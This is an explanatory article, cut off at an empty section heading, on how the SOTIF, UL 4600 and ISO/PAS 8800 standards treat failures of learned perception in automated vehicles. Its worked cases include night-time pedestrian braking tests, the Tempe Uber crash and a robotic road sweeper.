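# How SOTIF, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 treat insufficiencies of learned perception

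## What are these standards, and why do they treat perception as a problem of its own?

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are safety documents for road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and the American body UL Standards & Engagement publishes UL 4600. ISO 21448 is also called SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". All three address a danger that the older automotive standard ISO 26262 does not cover. Even when every part of a vehicle works as built, the vehicle can cause harm because its software's description of the road is wrong.

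### From sensor data to the brakes

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce streams of numbers. Perception, meaning the sensors and the software that interprets their data, turns those numbers into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. Each item in the description, such as "pedestrian, 30 m ahead", is a perceptual symbol. Perception is "learned" when a neural network trained on large sets of examples produces the symbols. At each moment, perception passes its current symbols, called the object list, to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's manoeuvre and path. The planner then sends commands to the actuators, which brake, steer and accelerate. In this design the planner receives only the object list and not the sensor data, so if the list omits a pedestrian, even a flawless planner will drive as though the pedestrian were not there.

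Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is an everyday example of this chain. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing a dark test road, varying its clothing and the street lighting over 167 trials. When the mannequin wore black and the crossing was lit to 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by an average of 84% before impact and the Honda CR-V by 39%. When the mannequin had reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person, neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed at all under any lighting. The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit the mannequin once in 53 trials.

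Nobody reported a defect in the Honda or the Mazda, and the cause remains unknown. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the human outline into segments, and conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are "too brittle" for variations in how pedestrians look. Three cars, with at most three trials per condition, are weak evidence about the whole market, but the Subaru's results show that a production car of the same year could do the task.

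The study also did not settle whether real work clothing, which has strips on fluorescent cloth, would have the same effect. AAA, the American motoring association, later ran tests that included such clothing. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025. But when AAA dressed its robotic pedestrian in the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews, night-time results for four vehicles ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

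### Why "pedestrian" has no specification over pixels

Engineers can write down exactly what most software should do. A sorting routine, for instance, must return the same items it received, in ascending order. This rule covers every possible input, and anyone can check any output against it.

No comparable sentence exists for a pedestrian detector. A two-megapixel colour image consists of about six million numbers, each between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than fourteen million digits. A specification would have to pick out the images that contain a pedestrian. Verbal descriptions fail to do this. For example, "an upright figure with a head and two legs" excludes a wheelchair user and someone half hidden by a van, but includes a shop-window dummy. Developers therefore supply examples instead of a rule. People mark the pedestrians in a large collection of images, which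 defines the right answer for those images only. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs agree with most of the marks.

A larger collection would not remove the difficulty, because the pixels alone do not determine whether a pedestrian is present. Let *w* be the actual state of the road, *s*(*w*) the sensor data it produces and *f* the detector. The detector is correct if *f*(*s*(*w*)) reports a pedestrian exactly when *w* contains one. Suppose *w*₁ is a road with a person in black beyond the reach of the headlights, *w*₂ is the same road with nobody on it, and both produce the same sensor data. Since *s*(*w*₁) = *s*(*w*₂), any *f* gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Extra sensors and a sequence of images make such coincidences rarer, but the software still cannot check from its own inputs whether it is correct.

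A detector can therefore run exactly as built and still miss a person wearing reflective strips, even after its developers confirm that the code multiplies the trained weights correctly, the memory holds no corrupted values and each answer arrives on time. For the planner, by contrast, engineers can state a precise rule, such as "Brake if the object list contains a pedestrian on the path within stopping distance", and test the software against it, because the rule's terms are already symbols.

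### The gap in ISO 26262

Car makers had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, long before they had learned detectors. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its users identify the hazards that a malfunction could create, set safety goals for the vehicle, and avoid or control the faults that could violate those goals. These faults can be random, such as a memory cell flipping its value, or systematic, such as a programming mistake shared by every copy of the software.

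A fault in this sense is a departure from what the designers intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) states in its introduction that the older ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The draft third edition of ISO 26262 limits its scope in the same way. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, which went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, excludes from its scope "the nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they perform when nothing has broken. This excludes cases where a camera and a detector are both working but together miss a pedestrian.

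ISO 21448 covers that side. Its introduction lists example causes of hazardous behaviour in vehicles free of such faults, starting with "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment", followed by poor robustness to variations in sensor input and unexpected decisions by the planning algorithm. ISO adds that these factors matter particularly where a system uses machine learning. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be in the specification, as when nobody wrote down that an emergency brake must respond to wheelchair users, or in performance, as when the specification includes wheelchair users but the detector misses them. A triggering condition is a condition of the driving scenario that activates the weakness, as the reflective strips may have done.

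ISO covers functional insufficiencies in a separate standard because their remedies differ from those for other systematic faults, though it grants that they could be read as systematic faults too. A poor detector, for instance, could be called a systematic fault because its designers made it badly. ISO's reasoning is sound for perception. Engineers find systematic faults by comparing the product with its specification, but they have no complete specification of "pedestrian". They must instead search for the situations in which the detector fails, estimate how often those arise, and decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. The distinction is still unclear in places. For example, a batch of mislabelled training images could count as a development mistake or as the source of an insufficiency.

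### ISO 21448: driver assistance and automation

ISO published ISO 21448 as a full International Standard in June 2022, three years after a preliminary version. The 2022 text extended the scope to every level of driving automation, from level 1, where the car helps with either steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives itself everywhere. It also added a clause on the period after customers start using the function. The standard covers emergency intervention systems, so it applies to the braking systems that Kidd and Spivey tested, even though a person drives the car. It does not cover cyberattacks, or functions such as airbags and stability control, for which ISO considers the existing methods well established.

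ISO sells the full text, but the table of contents is public. It lists a subclause on a "Sense-Plan-Act model", and the clause on known scenarios has separate headings for verifying sensing, planning algorithms, actuation and the integrated system. Perception therefore has its own verification step, ahead of any test of the whole vehicle.

### UL 4600 and the idea of a safety case

UL 4600 first appeared in 2020. Its third edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks and was still listed as the most recent in the American National Standards Institute's catalogue in June 2026. Its scope is narrower than that of ISO 21448 in that UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes operation without human supervision and excludes driver vigilance. It therefore covers a driverless taxi but not an emergency braking system in a car with a human driver. Its scope is also wider in that the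 "item" under assessment includes infrastructure, support services and maintenance wherever these affect safety. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the committee that approved it included developers, suppliers, consumer advocates, assessment organisations and academics.

The standard is built around the safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. A safety case contains claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. For a driverless taxi, the claim "the vehicle does not hit pedestrians" might rest on separate claims about the object list, the planner and the brakes, each supported by its own tests or analyses.

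The connecting reasoning is often the weak part, as the Honda CR-V illustrates. The car was rated "advanced" in an earlier night-time evaluation by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded Kidd and Spivey's work. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) explains that the mannequins in that evaluation wore black shirts and blue trousers. In the later tests, with other clothing and lighting, the CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of runs. The rating was sound evidence about one outfit, but anyone who inferred from it that the car brakes for pedestrians at night was also assuming, without stating it, that clothing makes little difference. A safety case is meant to state such assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

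UL 4600 relies on that process of argument and review to judge safety. According to UL, the standard does not define pass/fail criteria for safety or acceptable levels of risk. Its scope describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Conformance involves both self-assessment and independent assessment.

### ISO/PAS 8800: the extension for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), was published in December 2024 and is the newest of the three documents. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a less settled form of ISO document than an International Standard. The document states that detailed requirements on process or product are not possible because AI has so many applications and changes so fast. It concentrates instead on how a project builds its own assurance argument, which UL 4600 calls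 a safety case, for the AI elements in a vehicle.

ISO/PAS 8800 takes much of its structure from older standards, adapting ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and extending ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies. It leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to those two standards and to others that deal with the whole vehicle. A team with a learned pedestrian detector would thus use ISO 21448 to establish what a missed pedestrian can lead to, and ISO/PAS 8800 for requirements on the network and its training data. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI outside perception, such as an engine controller that uses AI to tune its performance. ISO 21448 does not apply there because the controller needs no awareness of the road. Although ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning, ISO notes that it does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, the kind most common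 in perception.

A fourth document, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), combines these approaches for automated driving. It gives guidance on a safety case for level 3 vehicles, in which a person must take over on request, and level 4 vehicles, which need no such help within their design limits. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these vehicles.

### Revisions under way in late 2026

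ISO is revising all of its documents in this group. A second edition of ISO 21448 will replace the 2022 text. On 3 July 2026, ISO began studying a working draft, an early stage at which the committee's experts are still writing the content. The scope statement attached to that draft matches the one from 2022. ISO/TS 5083 has been in line for revision since December 2025. BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, a page from the British standards body, gives February 2027 as the start of drafting.

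ISO/PAS 8800 faces a larger change. ISO first considered a specification in several parts, but in March 2026 it abandoned the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* in that form. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 will apply to any AI technology. Its scope leaves more detailed requirements for particular methods, including machine learning, to later parts, so the rules most specific to learned perception will come after the general ones.

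Two ISO technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements, are to accompany this work. The German standards institute DIN lists them as TR 25016, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and TR 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and records 2 June 2026 as the start date for both. Until the new texts appear, developers work with ISO 21448 (2022), UL 4600 (2023) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

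## How does SOTIF find the conditions under which perception misleads the vehicle?

Developers who follow ISO 21448 work out what could cause a perception error, what the vehicle would then do and who could be hurt. They test the conditions they suspect, change the function where the result is unacceptable, and separately estimate the risk from conditions they have overlooked. ISO calls the chain from a weakness in perception to an injury the "SOTIF-related hazardous event model". Only the title of the subclause on this model is public, but an earlier draft of the standard and several research papers show how the model's parts are connected.

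### The hazardous-event model

Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an automated road sweeper on a campus road. The sweeper's camera recognises pedestrians, and its two lidars detect kerbs and other obstacles. When strong evening sun was behind a pedestrian, the camera software failed to recognise the person. The lidar still detected an object, but the software treated it as a static obstacle, so the sweeper steered around the person when it should have stopped and waited.

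The model divides this event into five links. The functional insufficiency is the recognition software's inability to pick out a person against bright light, and the low sun is the triggering condition. Together they cause an output insufficiency, which is a wrong or inadequate output of one element. In this case, the element outputs the symbol "static obstacle" instead of "pedestrian". The hazardous behaviour is defined at the level of the whole vehicle, which drives around a person who may start walking. Harm follows only if the pedestrian steps into the new path and nobody stops the sweeper in time.

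Accounts differ about the first two links in the chain. Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), draws an arrow from triggering conditions to functional insufficiencies, which suggests that the sun produces the weakness. In ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), the draft that went to a vote before the standard was published, the two act in combination. The draft's version is more useful because the weakness is present at all hours, and developers can break the chain at either point, by improving the recognition software or by keeping the sweeper parked at sunset.

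The draft's definition also limits functional insufficiencies to weaknesses that can lead to hazardous behaviour. Until engineers have established that a weakness can do so, they call it "potential". They therefore need to know what the planner does with each error, as well as the detector's error rate. For example, when a pedestrian sat by the road, the sweeper only hesitated before it braked.

### Insufficiencies of specification and of performance

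A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance, as the example of wheelchair users showed. (The draft and many research papers call a performance insufficiency a "performance limitation".) According to ISO, specification gaps can occur in the description of the whole vehicle's function or of a single element's function, while performance insufficiencies concern only elements.

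With conventional software, an engineer can usually tell an insufficient specification from insufficient performance by reading the specification. This is harder with a learned detector, because its training data supply much of its specification. For example, the sweeper's camera also failed to classify a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian. If the people who labelled the training images were told to mark only people on foot, the detector learned what its makers asked for, and the specification was insufficient. If the images included thousands of correctly labelled skateboarders, the detector's performance was insufficient. If they included only three, both descriptions fit, because the data barely specified the case and the network failed to generalise from the few examples it had.

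One workable convention is to check whether a written requirement or labelling rule covers the case. If one does, a miss is a performance insufficiency, and if not, the specification needs fixing. The answer affects the remedy, since different teams would write a new labelling rule, collect more images or fit a better sensor.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. This gives four areas, numbered as follows.

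| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They improve the function until the vehicle handles known hazardous scenarios safely, which moves those scenarios into Area 1. They have to find unknown hazardous scenarios before they can address them, mainly through testing, and the search also turns up many harmless ones.

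Finding a hazardous scenario does not by itself make a vehicle safer. Kidd and Spivey found that two cars did not slow for a mannequin in reflective strips. Their finding moved that scenario from unknown to known, assuming the manufacturers had not already found it, but the cars still hit the mannequin. A good search can therefore enlarge Area 2 until engineers change the function.

Adee uses "unknown" for unforeseen conditions, but also for cases where engineers have identified a triggering condition but do not know how the system responds to it, and for cases where familiar conditions combine, such as dense traffic and partly hidden vehicles. New unknown hazardous scenarios can also appear whenever the system or its surroundings change.

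The areas are conceptual, and nobody can measure them by counting scenarios, because any scenario can be divided into endless variants. The criterion in the standard's flowchart, which Adee reproduces, is whether the chance of encountering an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is small enough, so a condition that occurs every evening matters more than a hundred that each occur once a decade.

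### From design to modification: Clauses 5 to 8

SOTIF work starts in Clause 5, where developers describe the function and its design. For an emergency brake, they would specify which road users the brake must respond to, at which speeds, and which sensors it relies on. One of the clause's public headings covers performance insufficiencies and countermeasures, so developers consider known sensor weaknesses before they build anything.

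In Clause 6, developers identify hazards at the vehicle level, regardless of cause, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking hard for no reason. They then evaluate the risk and set acceptance criteria for any risk that will remain. According to the flowchart, they also ask whether the people involved can generally control the situation, for instance by braking themselves.

In Clause 7, developers look for potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them, then judge whether the system's expected response is acceptable. Three public subheadings cover, respectively, planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. None mentions the recognition software between sensor and planner, although the contents list of the 2021 draft shows annexes on verifying perception systems and on machine learning.

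If the expected response is unacceptable, developers make changes under Clause 8. Adee's list of measures includes better sensors, a second type of sensor, an improved recognition algorithm and software that detects a blocked sensor. Developers can also restrict the function, by ruling out certain roads or times of day, or hand control back to a person. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis.

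Restricting a vehicle's operating conditions is attractive for learned perception because engineers can often say where a detector fails long before they can fix it. But the vehicle must be able to detect the conditions it has to avoid. A sweeper that must not operate in low sun has to recognise low sun, and a rule against driving near skateboarders would require the vehicle to recognise skateboarders, which is what its detector fails to do.

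### Separate checks on sensing and planning

Clause 10, which covers known scenarios, puts the separate checks on sensing and planning before the integrated test. This affects the object list, the interface between sensing and planning.

Engineers who test a planner alone must give it an object list from a simulation or a recorded drive. If the list is accurate, the test shows how the planner drives when perception is right. To test sensing alone, they compare its output with a trusted reference and count the errors, but the count does not show which errors the planner can tolerate. Sensing and planning can each pass their tests and still be dangerous together, unless someone has written down which errors sensing may make and planning must tolerate. The public table of contents lists no subclause for recording these errors, though the paid text may cover this under another heading.

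The integrated test exposes the planner to real perception errors, but only those that happen to occur during the test. Errors that unfold over several seconds are especially easy to miss, such as when an object's classification keeps changing.

### The Tempe crash

Such a sequence preceded a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had converted into an automated test vehicle hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the crash fits the SOTIF model well. However, ATG did not breach ISO 21448, because the preliminary version appeared a year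 later and the standard covers series production vehicles, not prototypes.

ATG's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and then predicted its path. It based the prediction on the class's usual goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its positions from before the change.

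| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
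| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner prepared to steer around the object, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Avoiding a collision now required braking harder than the 7 m/s² that ATG allowed. ATG had programmed a one-second pause before braking in such emergencies because it worried about false alarms. After the pause, braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision. The system therefore sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

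A correct prediction slightly earlier would probably have let the car stop before impact. Based on NTSB's figures, the car was about 46 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision. Within ATG's own limits on braking force and how quickly that force could build up, a car at that speed can stop in about 42 m, ignoring any processing delay.

The three weaknesses that NTSB identified fall on different sides of the line between specification and performance:

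- **Changing classifications.** This was a performance insufficiency, since the software had a class for pedestrians and failed to use it. There is some doubt, because NTSB gives two accounts. Its factual section says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, while its analysis treats the failure to identify her and the missing provision for such crossings as separate causes. On the first account, the misclassification also goes back to the specification.
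- **Discarded tracking history.** This was an insufficiency of specification. The software followed a rule that its designers had chosen, and the rule worked badly for any object whose class kept changing.
- **No provision for a pedestrian away from a crossing.** This too was an insufficiency of specification, because the designers had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing in such places.

The danger came from combining perception that kept changing the woman's class with path prediction that relied on a stable one. If the software had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted a crossing path from her observed speed, even without an assigned goal. If it had kept her earlier positions, it would have had evidence of sideways movement despite the changing labels.

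The last link in the model runs from hazardous behaviour to harm. In this crash, the operator was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone, and NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 calls this "reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse", meaning misuse that keeps the driver from controlling the system's hazardous behaviour. ATG had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere.

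ATG's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions, and their training covered such crossings, so people in the company knew the triggering condition. Under Adee's account, the scenario would still fall in the unknown area if nobody had examined how the software would respond. Whether or not the scenario counted as known, experience on the road had not led to a change in the specification.

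ATG later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that ATG replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. That version correctly classified the woman when she was about 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. ATG ran this simulation itself, on an event it already knew, and the version included several changes. The result suggests that the company had dealt with this scenario, but it does not isolate the effect of the tracking history or show how the new version handles other scenarios.

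### Searching by expert analysis

ATG could have learned of the problem from its operators, but developers need a method for finding conditions that nobody has yet encountered. Adee, Gansch and colleagues note in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021) that SOTIF offers a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors but no concrete method for identifying new triggering conditions. The standard refers to three established kinds of safety analysis, which all depend mainly on experts.

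In a cause tree, experts start with an unwanted event, such as a missed pedestrian, and branch backwards to the causes that could combine to produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each element in turn and ask how it could go wrong and what the effect would be. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the vehicle as a control loop. Experts list commands that would be unsafe in some situation, then ask what could lead the controller to give them.

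Adee reproduces an STPA example from the standard in which a highway pilot gives no brake command although a collision is imminent. It wrongly treats the road as clear because it received inadequate information about an obstacle's position or speed. Possible triggers include a blocked sensor, a badly mounted one and a message delayed by a busy data connection. The example shows that STPA is useful for perception because it ties a wrong symbol to a particular wrong action. It also shows that faults and triggering conditions can be hard to tell apart, since a badly mounted sensor looks more like a fault than a condition of the driving scenario.

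According to Adee, the older methods make assumptions that do not hold in traffic. Cause trees treat events as either happening or not, though rain and light vary continuously. They also treat basic causes as independent, though weather affects the road surface, reflections and visibility together. FMEA covers one weakness at a time, so it would have been poorly suited to the Tempe crash, where several combined. Experts can work around some of these limits, but they still have to think of the condition first.

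### Searching with an ontology

Xing and colleagues tried to make the experts' work more systematic by building two ontologies, which are organised catalogues of concepts and their relations. One covers things in the environment that can disturb perception, and the other covers the stages of perception.

The first catalogue is divided into things the vehicle must perceive, such as pedestrians and obstacles, things it should ignore, such as leaves and litter, and conditions such as rain and sunlight. Each entry has properties, for example colour, surface material or shape. The second catalogue covers the steps between the sensor's signal and the recognised object. For a lidar, these run from sending out the laser pulse, through its reflection and return, to classification and tracking.

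The analyst then pairs each property with each stage, assumes the worst plausible case and notes the likely effect. For instance, a very dark surface weakens the reflected laser signal, so a carton of poorly reflecting material could be a triggering condition. Finally, the analyst roughly grades how probable each condition is and how serious its effect would be.

Seven sources of disturbance produced 87 triggering conditions for the road sweeper. Xing and colleagues tested 20 of them in the field, and 15 caused unexpected behaviour. For two of these, one of them water droplets on the lidar, the paper reports a collision in some passages and a near collision in others, and its results table records that a safety driver intervened. Six more led the vehicle to misclassify something and behave riskily as a result. Five made it hesitate in front of a pedestrian, and two caused unintended behaviour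 without a hazard. When fallen leaves partly covered the camera, the sweeper drove on because it had no effective way of checking whether its sensors were usable.

Fifteen out of 20 is a good yield, and it shows the method produces conditions worth testing. But the researchers chose the 20 as typical examples and had developed the vehicle themselves, so the yield might be lower among the other 67. More importantly, the yield doesn't measure how many real conditions were missing from the list. To estimate that, someone would have to compare the list with conditions found independently, for example in months of ordinary operation. The descriptions are also verbal, so a test engineer who reads "strong sunlight behind the pedestrian" can't tell how strong or at what angle. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

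### Searching in driving data

A third approach looks for these conditions in records of the detector's output. Adee's thesis applies it to software that finds vehicles in lidar data. Experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others and with what probabilities. Here, factors such as weather, reflections and occlusion (one object hiding another) influence the chance that the detector misses a vehicle. The probabilities are learned from labelled drives. A statistical test then picks out scenes that should almost never occur if the diagram is right, and experts inspect them for causes it leaves out.

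For missed vehicles, the experts could suggest a cause in slightly more than half of the scenes. They most often suggested traffic density and vehicle dimensions. In eight scenes they suspected an error in the labels, so the detector may not have been wrong.

The next step was to add a suggested cause to the diagram and run the test again. Adding traffic density as a cause of misses reduced the number of improbable scenes by about 25%, and the experts accepted it. Adding vehicle activity increased the number by 29%, so they rejected it. Adding the type of road reduced the number by only 4%, which they considered inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from cities.

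Adding the new factor also changed the estimates for an existing one. In one part of the area around the car, the estimated chance of missing a largely hidden vehicle rose from 0.79 to 0.95 when Adee separated the effect of occlusion from that of traffic density. If engineers had set a limit of 0.8 there, they would have wrongly accepted the detector based on the first figure.

This method can reveal conditions that no expert had listed, which the ontology cannot do unless someone has entered the relevant concept. However, it misses conditions that never occurred during the recorded drives, because they leave no improbable scene to inspect, and a condition that nobody labelled is hard to confirm. Adee adds that a diagram can pass the test and still be wrong, because traffic density might act through a third factor that the diagram omits.

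The wider literature has similar limits. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. Several of the papers extend STPA or use Bayesian networks. The limitations acknowledged in the papers include dependence on expert knowledge, methods demonstrated on a single function, and a lack of tests in real traffic. The data are often narrow too, and one widely used accident database covers only Germany. The methods complement one another, but a developer who used all of them would still rely on the experience of similar experts and on the roads where the test cars had driven.

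### Can the list ever be complete?

Critics of SOTIF can therefore object that its central activity, the search for triggering conditions, has no natural end. However many conditions a team finds, the list can't show whether any are missing. Adee points out that the standard offers several techniques for covering the possible influences on a system, but no argument that they are exhaustive.

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate unknown hazardous scenarios separately and show that the remaining risk from them meets the acceptance criteria. The standard therefore does not rely on a complete list of conditions. According to Adee, the methods include randomised inputs, robustness tests and driving the whole vehicle through unusual situations. Without identifying the unlisted conditions, developers can still estimate how often they would cause hazardous behaviour.

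The reply is sound if the tests resemble future driving. Randomised simulation only partly helps, because it varies only the factors that someone has programmed. A simulator without reflective strips will never produce a pedestrian wearing them, however many runs it makes. Driving on real roads includes conditions that nobody thought of, but at their natural frequency, so finding the rare and dangerous ones requires very long distances. The estimate can also become outdated, because new software can introduce new weaknesses and streets change, for instance when delivery robots start using them. Monitoring vehicles in operation, under Clause 13, is partly a way to catch what earlier work missed.

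Crash frequency also cannot replace the search for these conditions. ATG made 50,000 trips around an 11.2-mile loop, or about 560,000 miles. Counting earlier crashes on that route would not have revealed that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Engineers could have found that rule by reading the design and asking what would happen if the labels were unstable.

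## What does ISO/PAS 8800 add for learned components?

Developers who use ISO/PAS 8800 trace the kind of insufficiency SOTIF describes back to the network's design and training data, where they can address it. Uber ATG's engineers could have read the rule in their tracking software that discarded an object's history, but a trained detector has no such rule. Its behaviour comes from millions of weights, and nobody can point to the ones that make it miss a wheelchair user. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

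### A causal model for the inside of a detector

Clause 6.7 contains the causal model. Only the titles of its three subclauses are public. They cover a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. According to ISO, the model is used to derive safety requirements for the AI system and measures to reduce risk.

An earlier model of this kind, from Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), is public in full. It starts with a cause, such as a gap in the training data, that leaves the network with an insufficiency. A particular input triggers the insufficiency, and the network produces an error, meaning a wrong output. If post-processing, the software that checks or corrects the network's outputs, does not catch the error, the whole system can act unsafely. AcademicJobs' *Simon Burton* credits Burton with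 leading the development of ISO/PAS 8800, so the two models probably have much in common.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test car fails to brake for a wheelchair user on a crossing. Engineers could work backwards through Burton's links like this:

| Link | Finding | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Perception reports a clear crossing | Read the logged object list |
| Failed post-processing | The tracker accepts an object only after three detections in a row, and the detector produced only scattered ones | Replay the log without the tracker's rule |
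| Error | The detector reports no pedestrian in most frames | Compare its output with hand-made labels |
| Triggering input | The person is seated, side-on, with a parked car hiding the wheels | Vary pose, angle and occlusion in new images |
| Insufficiency | The network relies on an upright outline | Test it on other seated people |
| Cause | The training data contain 12 wheelchair users among 100,000 pedestrians | Count pedestrians by type |

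The cause usually results from a decision. Here, the dataset requirements set a minimum number of pedestrians but no minimum for wheelchair users, and the people who collected the images followed those requirements.

The count in the last row is evidence that missing images caused the error, but not proof. Wheelchair users also sit lower than people on foot and so cover fewer pixels, and a network that works on shrunken images may miss them for that reason. To separate the two explanations, engineers could add wheelchair users to the training data, retrain the same network and see whether the misses become rarer. If they don't, engineers could try a higher image resolution next.

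A memory fault that corrupts a weight could produce the same miss. ISO (2024) covers such cases, since its scope includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. In Burton's model, existing functional safety methods address faults in the hardware and in the code that runs the network. The classes of root cause matter because more images of wheelchair users would not fix a corrupted weight.

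Classifying errors by their effect on safety is useful because most errors endanger nobody. A detector that misses a person in one frame out of thirty does no harm if the tracker retains the person's position. But if the detector misses the person in thirty successive frames, at 30 frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres without detecting them. Burton therefore suggests that requirements can limit the number of successive errors as well as the average rate.

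Burton sorts safety measures by when they act. Design-time measures, such as better data, address the causes of errors, while measures during operation, such as plausibility checks, keep the remaining errors from leading to unsafe actions. Analysts should also look for anything that weakens a measure. One of Burton's examples is a shortage of training data for certain classes. Wheelchair users are one such class, since ordinary drives record few of them.

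### The AI safety life cycle

ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI system as any system or component that uses at least one AI model. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) adopts this definition because other definitions of AI are broad and inconsistent. A pedestrian detector and the ordinary code around it can therefore form one AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, explains that the AI system and its models come under ISO/PAS 8800, but a conventional pre-processing component stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the AI system. For a detector, code that resizes camera images would come under ISO 26262. The battery study did not need ISO 21448 because its system has no complex sensors, but perception needs all three documents.

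The public contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a "reference AI safety life cycle". Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the requirements attached to it. The team responsible for the whole vehicle first allocates safety requirements to the AI system. The AI team then refines them and defines the input space, which is the range of conditions and sensor data the system must handle. The AI team also chooses an architecture, prepares the data, trains the network, and verifies and validates the result. It often has to return to an earlier step, for example when a test failure reveals that the input space leaves out an important condition. After release, data from the road can start the cycle again.

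In this cycle, the AI team must tell the team developing the wider system if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. A list of the known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur is a required work product. This partly addresses the problem that sensing and planning can each pass their own tests and still be dangerous together, because the planner's developers learn what the detector is known to get wrong. They still have to decide how the planner should handle each weakness, and the list includes only weaknesses that somebody has found.

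### Duties for the dataset

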